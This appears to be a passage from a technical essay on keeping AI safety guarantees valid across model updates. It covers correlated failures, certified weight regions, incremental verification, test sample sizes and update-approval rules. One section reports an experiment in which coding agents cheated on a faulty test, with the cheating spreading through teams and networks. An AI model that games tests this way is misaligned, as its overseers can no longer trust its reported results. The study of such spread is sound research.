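An update can change how often two components fail together without changing either contract. Suppose a retailer's agent and its filter run on different models, and each fails 5% of the time. The filter's maker then moves it to the agent's model. The filter still fails 5% of the time, so it satisfies the old contract, but the retailer may have lost most of its protection because the filter may now fail on the same inputs as the agent. A part that satisfies the old contract is always a safe replacement if the contracts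 are exact, but with probabilistic contracts it is safe only if the original calculation did not assume that the components fail independently.

### Bounds without independence

A deployer can avoid the assumption of independence by working with the worst case. For m components with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the probability that all of them succeed lies between

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) and the smallest of the rates.

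For two components, the lower limit is the formula that Vin and colleagues use. These limits, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, are the tightest possible when only the individual success rates are known. They loosen quickly as the number of components grows. The table assumes each component succeeds 95% of the time.

| Components | Worst case | If unrelated | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
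| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

With m components, the lower limit is zero, and therefore useless, whenever the average success rate is at most 1 − 1/m, which is 75% for four components. Twenty components that each succeed 99.9% of the time still have a lower limit of 98%, so the worst-case method suits parts that rarely fail, such as brakes and sensors, better than today's agents.

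Bhardwaj and colleagues raise the floor by measuring how often components succeed together. In their example, four agents run the same model on 717 missions, and each mission has 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A computer searches all the assignments of probabilities to these patterns that fit the measurements, allowing for sampling error, and the certified floor is the lowest probability it finds that all four agents succeed.

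Measurements of single agents and pairs gave a floor of 0.2455 on the probability that all four agents succeed. Adding the four groups of three raised it to 0.4116. Both floors are cautious, since all four agents succeeded in 53% of the missions. The method is unnecessary if someone has run all four agents on the same missions, because counting their joint successes supports a floor of about 50%. It is useful to a deployer that has tested the agents in smaller groups but never all together.

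Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can be dangerous, although it looks easier. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two cases with the same success rates for every component and every pair. All three components succeeded together 39% of the time in the first case, as the model predicted, but only 33% of the time in the second. In the second case, the model's lower bound on this rate was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions but in only 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data made the bound more precise without correcting the model.

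The certified floor applies only to the model versions, mission types and agent arrangement tested. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that a model upgrade invalidates it. A deployer that updates one of its four agents therefore has to measure the groups that include this agent again, repeating some of the joint testing that contracts were supposed to avoid.

### When one failure causes the next

An agent can also fail because it has seen another agent fail. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

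OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Other copies worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. After a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop it from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected code went on to cheat. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

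The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments do not show how often such a chain starts in real use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and used only programming tasks. But a first cheat is plausible. If 16 agents each cheat independently 7% of the time, at least one cheats in 69% of rounds.

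A test of a single agent would have produced a contract with a 93% guarantee against cheating. That figure is correct for an agent that works alone but badly wrong for one that reads its teammates' work. The developer could add the assumption that the record contains no accepted cheat, but the deployer would then need the other agents to guarantee this, and their guarantees rest on the same assumption. Such circular guarantees can hold only as long as no agent cheats before the record contains an accepted cheat, and here some agents do.

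### Is safety a property of parts?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argues that many accidents in complex systems happen although every component does exactly what its specification requires, because the danger lies in how the components interact. Her example is a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping centre, but is safe to fire only in the desert. Backups can make a system less safe by adding complexity. One experimental NASA aircraft had two versions of its control software, and every software problem in its flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions.

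If Leveson is right, satisfied component contracts prove little about the system. Contract theorists agree that a system has properties its parts lack, so they also write a contract for the whole system. Rushby's *Composing Safe Systems* recommends preventing unintended interactions by partitioning, which means separating components so that they can affect each other only through known connections. For intended interactions, it proposes having a computer examine a very abstract version of the design to help engineers work out what each component has to assume about the others.

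This answer works well when engineers can list the connections. In the braking example they are the distance, the brake command and a few shared resources such as processor time. Someone may still forget one, but the list is short enough to review. When agents exchange free text, almost anything can pass between them, including an example of how to cheat. Vaid's agents shared a record so that they could build on each other's work, and a deployer that removed it would lose that benefit.

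Partitioning also does not remove shared weaknesses, since copies of one model failed together even when they had no access to each other's output. A retailer would have to test those copies jointly after an update, even if it had separated them well.

Limiting what one agent passes to another reduces the need to retest them together after an update. If a policy agent passes only an order number and an approved amount to the refund agent, the retailer can test the refund agent against every kind of message it may receive. If the refund agent reads the policy agent's whole transcript, an update to the policy agent also changes the refund agent's input, and the retailer has to test the two together.

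## Can a developer certify in advance which changes are safe?

A developer cannot foresee every update its customers will make, but it might be able to certify a range of weights in advance. It would publish a lower and an upper limit for each weight, with a proof that every model within those limits passes a stated test. A deployer that fine-tuned the model would then only have to compare its new weights with the limits.

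*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute such limits. The models within them form a certified region. This resembles the check that Holthusen and colleagues designed for a parked car, because the demanding work is finished before anyone makes the update.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a controller computes f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, and its output must stay positive. x₁ is between 0.8 and 1, and x₂ is between 0 and 0.5. The output is lowest when x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, which gives 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the controller is safe.

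Now let each weight move by up to ε in either direction. In the worst case both weights fall, and the lowest output is

(2 − ε) × 0.8 − (1 + ε) × 0.5 = 1.1 − 1.3ε.

This is positive for any ε below 1.1 / 1.3 ≈ 0.846. The developer could choose ε = 0.8 and publish limits of 1.2 to 2.8 for the first weight and −1.8 to −0.2 for the second. Every controller with weights within those limits is safe, whatever caused the change.

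A deployer's fine-tune then moves the second weight from −1 to −2. This is outside the limits, so the check fails. But the new controller is safe, because it computes 2x₁ − 2x₂, which is never below 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. A failed check means only that the proof does not cover the update. The deployer can look for another proof or move the weight back to −1.8.

The developer could also have chosen better limits. If the first weight may fall by d₁ and the second by d₂, the lowest output is 1.1 − 0.8d₁ − 0.5d₂. Among boxes that allow equal movement up and down, the one with the largest area has d₁ just under 0.69 and d₂ just under 1.1. This box accepts the deployer's update but rejects a fall of 0.8 in the first weight, which the earlier limits allowed.

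### From two weights to a network

For a real network, write θ for the original weights and φ for a penalty, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A connected set T of possible weights is a certified region at level δ if it contains θ and

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

The average is over the inputs x that the model receives and their correct answers y. If δ is 0.1, every model in the region is at least 90% accurate on such inputs. A region containing only the original weights satisfies the definition but allows no updates, so the developer wants the largest region it can find.

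Finding the largest region of any shape is intractable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search among boxes, which have one lower and one upper limit per weight:

1. They take a box around the trained weights and compute, for each test example, the worst output that any model in the box could give. To do this, they carry the lower and upper limits of every value through the network, layer by layer. This costs at most four times as much as running the model once.
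2. They adjust the box to increase *size of the box + λ × (δ − average worst-case penalty)*. The number λ acts as a price, which rises while the box breaks the requirement and falls while it has room to spare.
3. They check the finished box against the real requirement. The search itself uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and gives the search no direction to follow.

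The calculation never underestimates the worst case, so every model in the resulting box meets the requirement on the examples checked. It may overestimate the worst case, which would make the box smaller than necessary.

A larger box is not always more useful. The search tends to widen the limits on weights that hardly affect the output and leave the important weights almost fixed. In one run, the boxes that left the most room for learning a new task appeared long before the box stopped growing. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search, and a deployer can use whichever suits its update.

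### Bringing an update back inside

If an update moves any weights outside the box, the deployer can set each one to its nearest limit, an operation called projection. It can do this after every training step, so that the rest of the training compensates for the restriction. The guarantee does not depend on the training method or data, so it would hold even if the deployer trained on openly harmful examples.

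A deployer can also scale down the whole update until it fits in the box. Every point on a straight line between two models in the box is in the box too, so some fraction of the update always fits. For the same reason, the average of two fine-tuned models from the box is certified. A model compressed by rounding its weights is also certified if every weight stays within its limits and the computer does its arithmetic as the proof assumes.

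Several requirements can apply at once. Suppose the two-weight controller's output must also stay below 2.5. Its highest output is 2 + ε, so this requirement allows any ε below 0.5. To meet both this requirement and the earlier one, the controller must stay in the smaller of the two boxes. In general, the developer computes one box per requirement and keeps the part they share. It can then add a requirement without recomputing the old boxes, but doing so can reduce the room for further updates and never increase it.

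A developer that still has its old test examples can regain some of that room by computing a new box around the current weights for all the requirements together.

### The error from a limited test

The definition refers to an average over all the inputs the model will meet, but the developer has only a sample. For penalties between 0 and 1, it can claim level δ with confidence 1 − β if

worst-case penalty on the sample + √(ln(1/β) / 2N) ≤ δ,

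where N is the number of examples. At 99% confidence, the extra term is 4.8 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.5 points for 10,000. If the worst model in the box is at least 95% accurate on 1,000 examples, the developer can promise 90.2%.

The examples must be a random sample of the inputs the promise covers, and the developer must not have used them to train the model or shape the box. To choose freely among ten saved boxes checked on the same 1,000 examples, the developer must divide β by ten, which raises the extra term to 5.9 points.

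The promise concerns an average, so it allows negative flips, which are cases that the old model handled and the updated one fails, as long as the total stays within δ. A bank's loan assistant could be certified at 90% and still fail every request from one small group of customers. The bank would need a separate requirement for that group, with enough examples to support it.

### Digits, photographs and hate speech

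Experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show that the guarantee can reduce accuracy on later tasks. In one, a small network with two image-processing layers and a final layer learned handwritten digits two at a time, and had to choose among all the digits it had seen so far. After the first pair, an ordinary box left the network so little room to change that it reached only 20% accuracy on the next task.

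They improved this by fixing some weights and letting the others change more. The best result without data from the next task was 39%. When they used a small sample from the next task to see which weights mattered, they fixed 82.5% of the weights and reached 73%, although results varied widely between runs. Such a sample is realistic if a company has planned its updates, as makers of medical devices sometimes do to get them approved in advance. But a developer with thousands of customers is unlikely to know what each of them will train for.

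Computing the box took only 13 of the 43 seconds spent training on two digit tasks. Ordinary training took 16 seconds in total.

For photographs, the researchers used ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights. They trained all of it on the first task, but afterwards changed and certified only the classifier at the end of the network. Their method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives at telling animals from vehicles. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the alternatives' actual accuracy, which is normal for a worst-case guarantee.

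The tests closest to language models used five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained a single layer on top to recognise hate speech in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. They computed a box for this layer, then updated it on five other collections, including tweets and messages with emoji. Restricting updates to the box sometimes reduced accuracy on the new collection, but some updates matched or beat an unrestricted baseline. In another test, a classifier trained to judge the mood of English reviews adapted to other languages about as well as it did with a standard method that provides no guarantees.

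The charts show a guaranteed minimum for the original task in each case, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe as non-trivial but conservative. However, these guarantees cover very small models: a layer that turns 1,024 numbers into two scores has only about 2,000 weights. The certificate also assumes the embedding model stays the same. If OpenAI replaced the one behind a company's filter, the layer would receive different numbers and the certificate would no longer apply.

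### Programs that choose actions

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified regions to policies, which are programs that choose an action in each situation. The method starts with a rule for recognising unsafe actions instead of a sample of test examples. In Frozen Lake, a simple game where an agent crosses ice to reach a goal, an action is unsafe if it could lead straight into a hole. Every policy in the certified region picks a safe action on every square where an unsafe one is possible.

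The check covers every square, so it has no sampling error. It requires a finite number of situations and actions, and at least one safe action in each dangerous situation. The agent must also always take the action it rates most likely to be best.

The proof requires the policy to give the M safe actions in a square a combined probability above M / (M + 1). With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds. At least one safe action then has a probability above one third, while all the unsafe actions together have less than one third, so the agent's most probable action is safe.

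The researchers trained agents on one lake and then on another with holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten runs on a four-by-four grid.

| Training on the new lake | Dangerous squares on the old lake handled safely | Attempts on the old lake without an unsafe step | Attempts on the old lake that reached the goal | Success on the new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
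| With a penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Within the certified region | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

One of the ten certified agents avoided every hole on the old lake but no longer reached the goal, because the region protects only safety. In a second game, where agents collect apples and avoid poisoned ones, the certified agents again handled every dangerous situation safely, while the others handled 93% of them safely. When the lakes were larger, at eight by eight squares, the restriction slightly reduced success on the new lake.

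The guarantee covers only the old lake, so an agent could stay inside the region and still walk into one of the new holes. A warehouse robot that adapted to a new building would still be safe in the old one, which is useful if it works in both. The owner would need separate evidence that it is safe in the new building. Anisimov and colleagues also note that the region may contain no policy that can do the new job.

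### Reusing parts of an old proof

If an update leaves the certified region, someone has to prove that the new model is safe. Researchers had already been trying to save time on this by reusing the parts of the old proof that remain valid.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the set of values that the old proof established for each layer. After an update, they check that each new layer maps every value in the previous layer's set to a value in its own set. If every layer passes and the last one produces only allowed outputs, the new network is safe.

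Each check is a small assume-guarantee contract, in which the set before a layer is the assumption and the set after it is the guarantee. Unchanged layers with unchanged sets need no check, and computers can check the others in parallel. If a layer fails its check, engineers can enlarge its set and carry the larger set forward until it fits into one of the old sets. If it never fits, they have to start over.

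The paper reports a test of this approach on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a track with a camera. The verification tools could not handle the whole network, so the checks covered only the layers after the image processing. Over four rounds of fine-tuning, rechecking took 38%, 4%, 5% and 9% of the original verification time, counting only the slowest of the checks that could run in parallel. The paper's 0.16% figure is for a wider range of inputs with the weights unchanged.

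When the surroundings change by widening the range of inputs, some old proofs can be extended to cover the new inputs. Suppose a proof puts a network's output between 1 and 8, and the output can change at most 100 times as fast as the input. If every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, the output moves by at most 2, so it stays between −1 and 10. That is acceptable if the limits are −10 and 10.

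Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, replaced each weight with an interval and verified all the networks in the intervals at once. These intervals form a certified region, although Wei and Liu did not call it that or search for the largest one. Their network predicted a person's movements and adjusted its weights after every step. It had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

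Verifying this network from scratch took 11.55 seconds per step. Verifiers often split the possible inputs into pieces to get a more precise result, and reusing the old pieces cut the time to 3.9 seconds. Using the intervals as well cut it to 0.43 seconds. When only the last layer changed, the combined methods took 0.12 seconds instead of 11.4. But the full calculation had proved the requirement for only 93.7% of the possible inputs, so the fast version could at best confirm an incomplete result.

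*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses verifiers that can settle every case given enough time. These verifiers split a hard problem into simpler ones, for example by assuming first that a certain neuron is on and then that it is off. The splits form a tree. To verify an updated network, the method starts with the old network's tree, leaves out the splits that helped little, and proves each remaining case again for the new weights. A poor tree can therefore slow verification but cannot produce a false proof.

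The tests covered compressed networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons. On average, verification was 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft system ACAS Xu. The speedup was smaller when the weights changed more. For one digit classifier, verification was 4.4 times as fast after compression to 16 bits per weight, but only 2.0 times as fast after compression to 8 bits. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

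They also calculated how far the last layer's weights can move before the old tree may need new splits. For the two-weight controller, their formula divides the lowest output, 1.1, by the greatest possible input length, √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118. This gives a limit of 0.98, so the update that moved the second weight by 1 narrowly fails the test even though it is safe.

### When reuse does not pay

Different proofs about the same network can also share steps. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) store an intermediate result from one proof and reuse it in others. Suppose they have proved that a network still recognises a handwritten 7 after slight changes to every pixel. Part of that proof is a box of values at a middle layer, all of which lead to the answer 7. If a different disturbance, such as a small patch on the image, produces only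 values inside this box at that layer, the rest of the proof is already done.

In one network, the box at the first layer covered 61% of the tested patches, and the box at the fifth layer covered 83%. But a match at a late layer saves less work because the verifier has already processed most of the network.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that how well the earlier method works depends heavily on how the network was trained. On some networks the stored boxes covered no new cases, and searching for matches made verification up to 14% slower. A box has to be large to cover many cases, but a large box leaves many neurons that could be either on or off. Each of these neurons makes the rest of the proof less precise, until the proof fails.

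They therefore built a tool that first tries 200 sample questions and uses stored boxes only where they are likely to save time. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier sharing method. Compared with no sharing, it ranged from slightly slower to about twice as fast.

| Work | What it reuses | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Yan | Sets of values for each layer | Last layers of a model car's vision network | 4% to 38% of the original time |
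| Wei and Liu | Intervals of weights and pieces of the input | 4 layers, 100 neurons per hidden layer | 4% of the original time |
| Ugare and colleagues | The tree of cases | 300 to 9,508 neurons | 2.4 and 3.8 times as fast on average |
| Das and colleagues | Boxes of values, for one unchanged network | 1,400 to 8,448 neurons | 1.13 times as fast as earlier sharing |

These results have different baselines, so the table does not show that reuse has become less effective over time. The largest savings came from small networks and very small updates. Das and colleagues did not test updates, which would make reuse harder because a stored box is valid only while the layers after it stay the same. A company is unlikely to get a hundredfold saving on every update.

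### Who needs what

| Method | What the developer needs | What the deployer needs for an update |
|---|---|---|
| Certified region | Weights, a specification and test examples | New weights and the region |
| Certified region for a policy | Weights and a rule that identifies every unsafe action | New weights and the region |
| Reuse of an old proof | Weights, a specification and a verifier | New weights, the specification, the old proof, a verifier and time to run it |

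A certified region lets deployers check their own updates without the test examples, so the developer can keep its safety tests private. Deployers have to trust the developer's calculation of the region, although an auditor with access to the examples could repeat it. The region contains two limits for every weight, which makes it about twice as large as the model, but comparing the updated weights with those limits takes little computation.

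A customer of a hosted model cannot compare weights because it has no access to them. If the customer fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers, the developer could apply the limits there and certify the result. This does not help a retailer that has to move to a new hosted model. The new model may have a different structure, and even if the structure is the same, fresh training will almost certainly put its weights far outside the old limits. Certified regions therefore suit changes that the deployer makes itself.

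### How far this is from a frontier language model

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that their method works in principle for a model of any size. In practice, the limits it calculates become less precise with every layer. In an example from Cheng and Yan, two neurons can each reach 3.1, and the next layer doubles their values and adds them. The simple calculation gives a maximum of 12.4. The true maximum is 6.2, because the inputs that make one neuron large make the other zero.

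An error of a factor of two is harmless in a single layer, but such errors can multiply through dozens of layers. To keep the final result within bounds, the search then has to narrow the limits on the early layers until those weights can hardly move. Faster computers do not solve this, because the calculation already takes little computing and the problem is its imprecision. More precise methods exist, but they take more computing. The basic method also assumes functions that never fall, and many language models use functions that fall slightly before they rise.

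Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about four million times as many weights as a layer with 2,000. A developer could certify only the last layer and require customers to leave the others unchanged. This might be worth trying for refusals, because Guo and colleagues traced much of the damage from fine-tuning to a point near the output. But a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the first token does not cover the whole answer.

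Writing the specification is probably the harder problem. Hate-speech detection suits the method because people have already labelled each comment, and software can compare the model's answer with the label. For refusals, a developer could measure the probability that the model begins its reply to a prohibited request with a refusal. The developer could also require the model to answer harmless requests, so that a model that refuses everything would fail.

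Even then, the guarantee would be an average over requests like those in the developer's sample, and attackers do not choose their requests at random. A model can also begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. For honesty or good advice, the developer has no formula to put into the calculation.

A retailer could use a certified region today for a hate-speech filter made of a fixed embedding model and one trainable layer. It could retrain that layer on its customers' messages and still know the filter's minimum accuracy on the original kind of text. It has no comparable way to certify the language model that answers those messages.

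## Can a deployer's own tests stand in for the full evaluation?

A retailer that moves to a new hosted model has no certified region to rely on, so it has to test the model by sending it requests and grading the answers. This works well for common failures that are easy to score, such as a broken output format, but badly for rare or dangerous ones, because ruling those out takes far more tests and the retailer's own records contain few examples.

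### A gate for updates

Chishti and colleagues propose that a deployer write down its requirements with measurable pass marks and group its test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would cause. A gate then blocks any update that misses a pass mark in any group. In their example of an assistant that writes code for other programs, the database code must pass more than 95% of the tests, all structured outputs must have the right format, and a security audit must find no violations.

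Scoring each group separately stops a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. If the gate blocks an update, the deployer can rewrite its prompts or switch to a fallback, then test again.

The researchers tried the scheme by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each one three to five times. The models' database and authentication code stayed stable, but their structured output varied. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. A program that reads such output could break even if the new model is better at coding.

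A few well-chosen prompts can find real incompatibilities, but the trial was too small to show how often such incompatibilities occur or how often the gate would block a good update. The researchers chose their pass marks by intuition. Some prompts passed in one run and failed in the next, and the researchers leave open how many runs are enough.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a model fails a proportion p of requests. It gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below p, a deployer needs enough clean tests to bring this probability down to 5%:

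n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests if none fails | Tests if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

If all 25 prompts in the Claude trial had passed, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high, since an agent that handles a million requests a month would fail about 1,000 times. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without a failure, which is about 100 hours of work if a person spends two minutes grading each answer.

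A strict gate also blocks good updates. A model that fails 0.05% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Allowing one failure in 4,742 tests raises this to 31%. Testing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the tests for each of 20 groups block a good update 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, the gate as a whole blocks 64% of good updates.

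### Repeated runs and missing customers

The table assumes independent tests, and repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. Suppose a retailer runs 100 prompts 30 times each. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the 3,000 runs are worth only 100 tests, and a clean result rules out a failure rate of 3%, not 0.1%. For cases in between, a common approximation is

effective tests = total runs / (1 + (r − 1)ρ),

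where r is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the retailer needs about 9,000 runs on 1,800 different prompts to match 2,995 independent tests.

New prompts therefore give a better estimate of the overall failure rate. Running the same prompt repeatedly helps find prompts that fail only occasionally. If a model mishandles a particular refund request one time in ten, five runs will miss the problem 59% of the time, and the retailer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

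The prompts must also be a random sample of what customers will ask. Suppose 2% of customers write in a language that the tests leave out, and the model fails 10% of their requests. That group alone produces an overall failure rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, and no number of tests in other languages would reveal it.

Dangerous requests are harder to test. If one conversation in 10,000 contains one, a random sample of 2,995 conversations has a 74% chance of containing none. The retailer then has to write such requests itself or use someone else's, and the result applies only to requests of that kind. As with the fine-tuned models described earlier, a different set of harmful requests can give a very different score. The developer's specialists have spent far longer on these tests, so this part of the full evaluation is the hardest to replace.

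### No worse than before

Often a deployer only wants to know that the new version is no worse than the old one. No finite test can prove that two versions are equally good, so the deployer sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will accept. If it runs the same cases through both versions, the number of cases it needs is roughly

n ≈ 6.2 × d / m²,

where m is the margin and d is the share of cases in which exactly one version fails. The factor 6.2 gives a 5% risk of accepting a version that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is equally good.

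Suppose one version fails where the other succeeds in 10% of cases. A deployer that accepts a rise of up to 5 percentage points in the failure rate then needs about 250 test cases, and one that accepts a rise of only 1 point needs about 6,200. If each version fails 0.1% of the time, their failures are independent, and the deployer accepts a rise to 0.2%, it needs about 12,000 cases, so comparing the new version with the old one does not avoid the need for a large test when failures are rare.

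### Answers that get lost

An update that passes such a comparison can still cause many negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* counted them in five updates to small downloadable models, each within a single family such as Llama or Qwen.

| Test | Correct answers lost | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general multiple choice) | 25–29% | −0.6 to +14.2 |
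| GPQA (hard science multiple choice) | 29–47% | +1.1 to +7.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3–24% | +3.1 to +35.6 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5–55% | +1.8 to +32.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 10–25% | +1.2 to +18.3 |
| MBPP (coding) | 10–14% | +2.2 to +15.0 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and test, yet every update failed some questions that the previous version had answered correctly. In the worst case, a new version of Mistral 7B failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that the old version had solved, even though overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate the losses, because the models scored close to chance on GPQA and many of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so the rates may not apply to frontier models.

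If an easily computed signal could predict which answers an update will break, a deployer could check only those answers. The researchers tested several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how differently the two versions rate the same text. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a random answer the update broke as riskier than a random answer the update preserved, so 50% is chance.

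The new model's confidence scored 82% to 85% on the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly. A deployer without an answer key cannot identify those questions, and the score fell to between 59% and 63% on the full set. Comparing the two versions' probabilities added more on harder maths and code, though not for every update. Combining several of these comparisons rarely did better than using the best one alone.

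The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three examples, this repaired 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it repaired 27% but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model failed on some requests that the new one had handled correctly. They chose the clue after seeing the results, which a deployer could not do. Many of the clues also need internal data that deployers cannot get from hosted models.

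### When the grader changes

Updating the model that grades the answers can also change the results. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the grading prompts fixed and changed only the model. The models rated how well a passage answers a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones.

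Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini as the grader cut exact agreement with people from 56% to 36% on one collection and from 60% to 39% on another. With a different prompt that splits the judgement into a list of questions, the same update raised agreement on the first collection from 39% to 45%. Chance probably doesn't explain differences this large, because three repeats with each of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical agreement. A deployer therefore can't judge a new grader without testing it with the prompt the deployer uses.

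Yu and colleagues report that the GPT update lost 28.0% of the old model's correct judgements, but this understates the loss. Losing 28% of them would lower agreement by only about 16 points, and agreement fell by at least 20. The figure fits their own formula if it is a share of all judgements, in which case GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of the correct ones. At the other extreme, the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3% by the same measure.

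If a retailer's grader changes, its agent's score could fall even though the agent is the same. Before switching graders, the retailer can have both mark the same stored answers and check a sample by hand.

### Small losses add up

After each accepted update, the new version usually becomes the standard for the next comparison. With a margin of 5 points, ten updates that each lose 1 point could all pass, for a total loss of 10. Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the same problem in a series of drugs, which can get steadily worse if each only has to be almost as good as the last.

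Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the approval of updates to software that diagnoses a disease. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it lost no more than 5 percentage points on either measure and improved at least one.

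In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. The table gives averages over 50 simulations of 200 rounds each.

| Approval rule | Updates accepted | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
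|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the last accepted version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every accepted version, within an error budget | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each update only with the original version allows later improvements to be lost. In a second simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. The software started at about 70% on both measures, so a version that fell from 80% back to 70% could still pass. The rule that compared only with the original accepted 42 updates and finished at 75%, while the rule with the error budget finished at 80%.

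The error budget limits how many mistakes the rule makes over time, where a mistake is accepting an update that is unacceptable compared with any version accepted earlier. In the simulations, the rule had to keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Testing a proposal uses some of the budget, which is restored once the test drops out of the window. In a variant of the rule, the budget also grows whenever an update proves better than the previous benchmark, so a developer that keeps improving the model gets faster approvals.

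The protection slows improvement somewhat. When every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, all the rules that accepted updates ended at about 80%, but average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.7% with this variant, 77.1% when comparing with the last version and 79.0% when accepting everything.

These guarantees require fresh cases with known answers, collected after the developer has finalized the new version. A retailer that reuses the same 500 conversations for every update loses the protection, because it will gradually tune its prompts to those conversations. Feng and colleagues also found that no such rule can control errors indefinitely without becoming very slow to accept improvements. They suggest that experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic rule. Full evaluations would then still be needed, but local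 checks would make them less frequent.

### When conditions shift

The error budget works only if the versions' relative performance stays roughly the same over time. In a simulation where the better version kept changing, the rule accepted updates that did well on recent data and then did badly. The updated model ended with a specificity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original version without updates.

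Refusing all updates doesn't solve the problem either. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, trained a model on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict star ratings from their text. Without updates, the model's average error grew from 0.85 stars to 1.15 over the following decade.

Feng's alternative runs several approval rules side by side and gives more weight to those that have worked well recently. The system can also abstain, which counts as a fixed loss. For a retailer, abstaining could mean passing the customer to a human. Feng proves that the average loss stays below this fixed loss plus a chosen margin, as long as conditions change by no more than a set amount from one round to the next.

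When predicting deaths from hospital records from 2009 to 2019, the method kept the average loss at about 0.08, where abstaining counted as a loss of 0.1. Accepting every update without testing gave a slightly lower loss, 0.075, but that was only clear afterwards. In simulations where conditions shifted whenever one particular rule accepted an update, the method learned to abstain more often.

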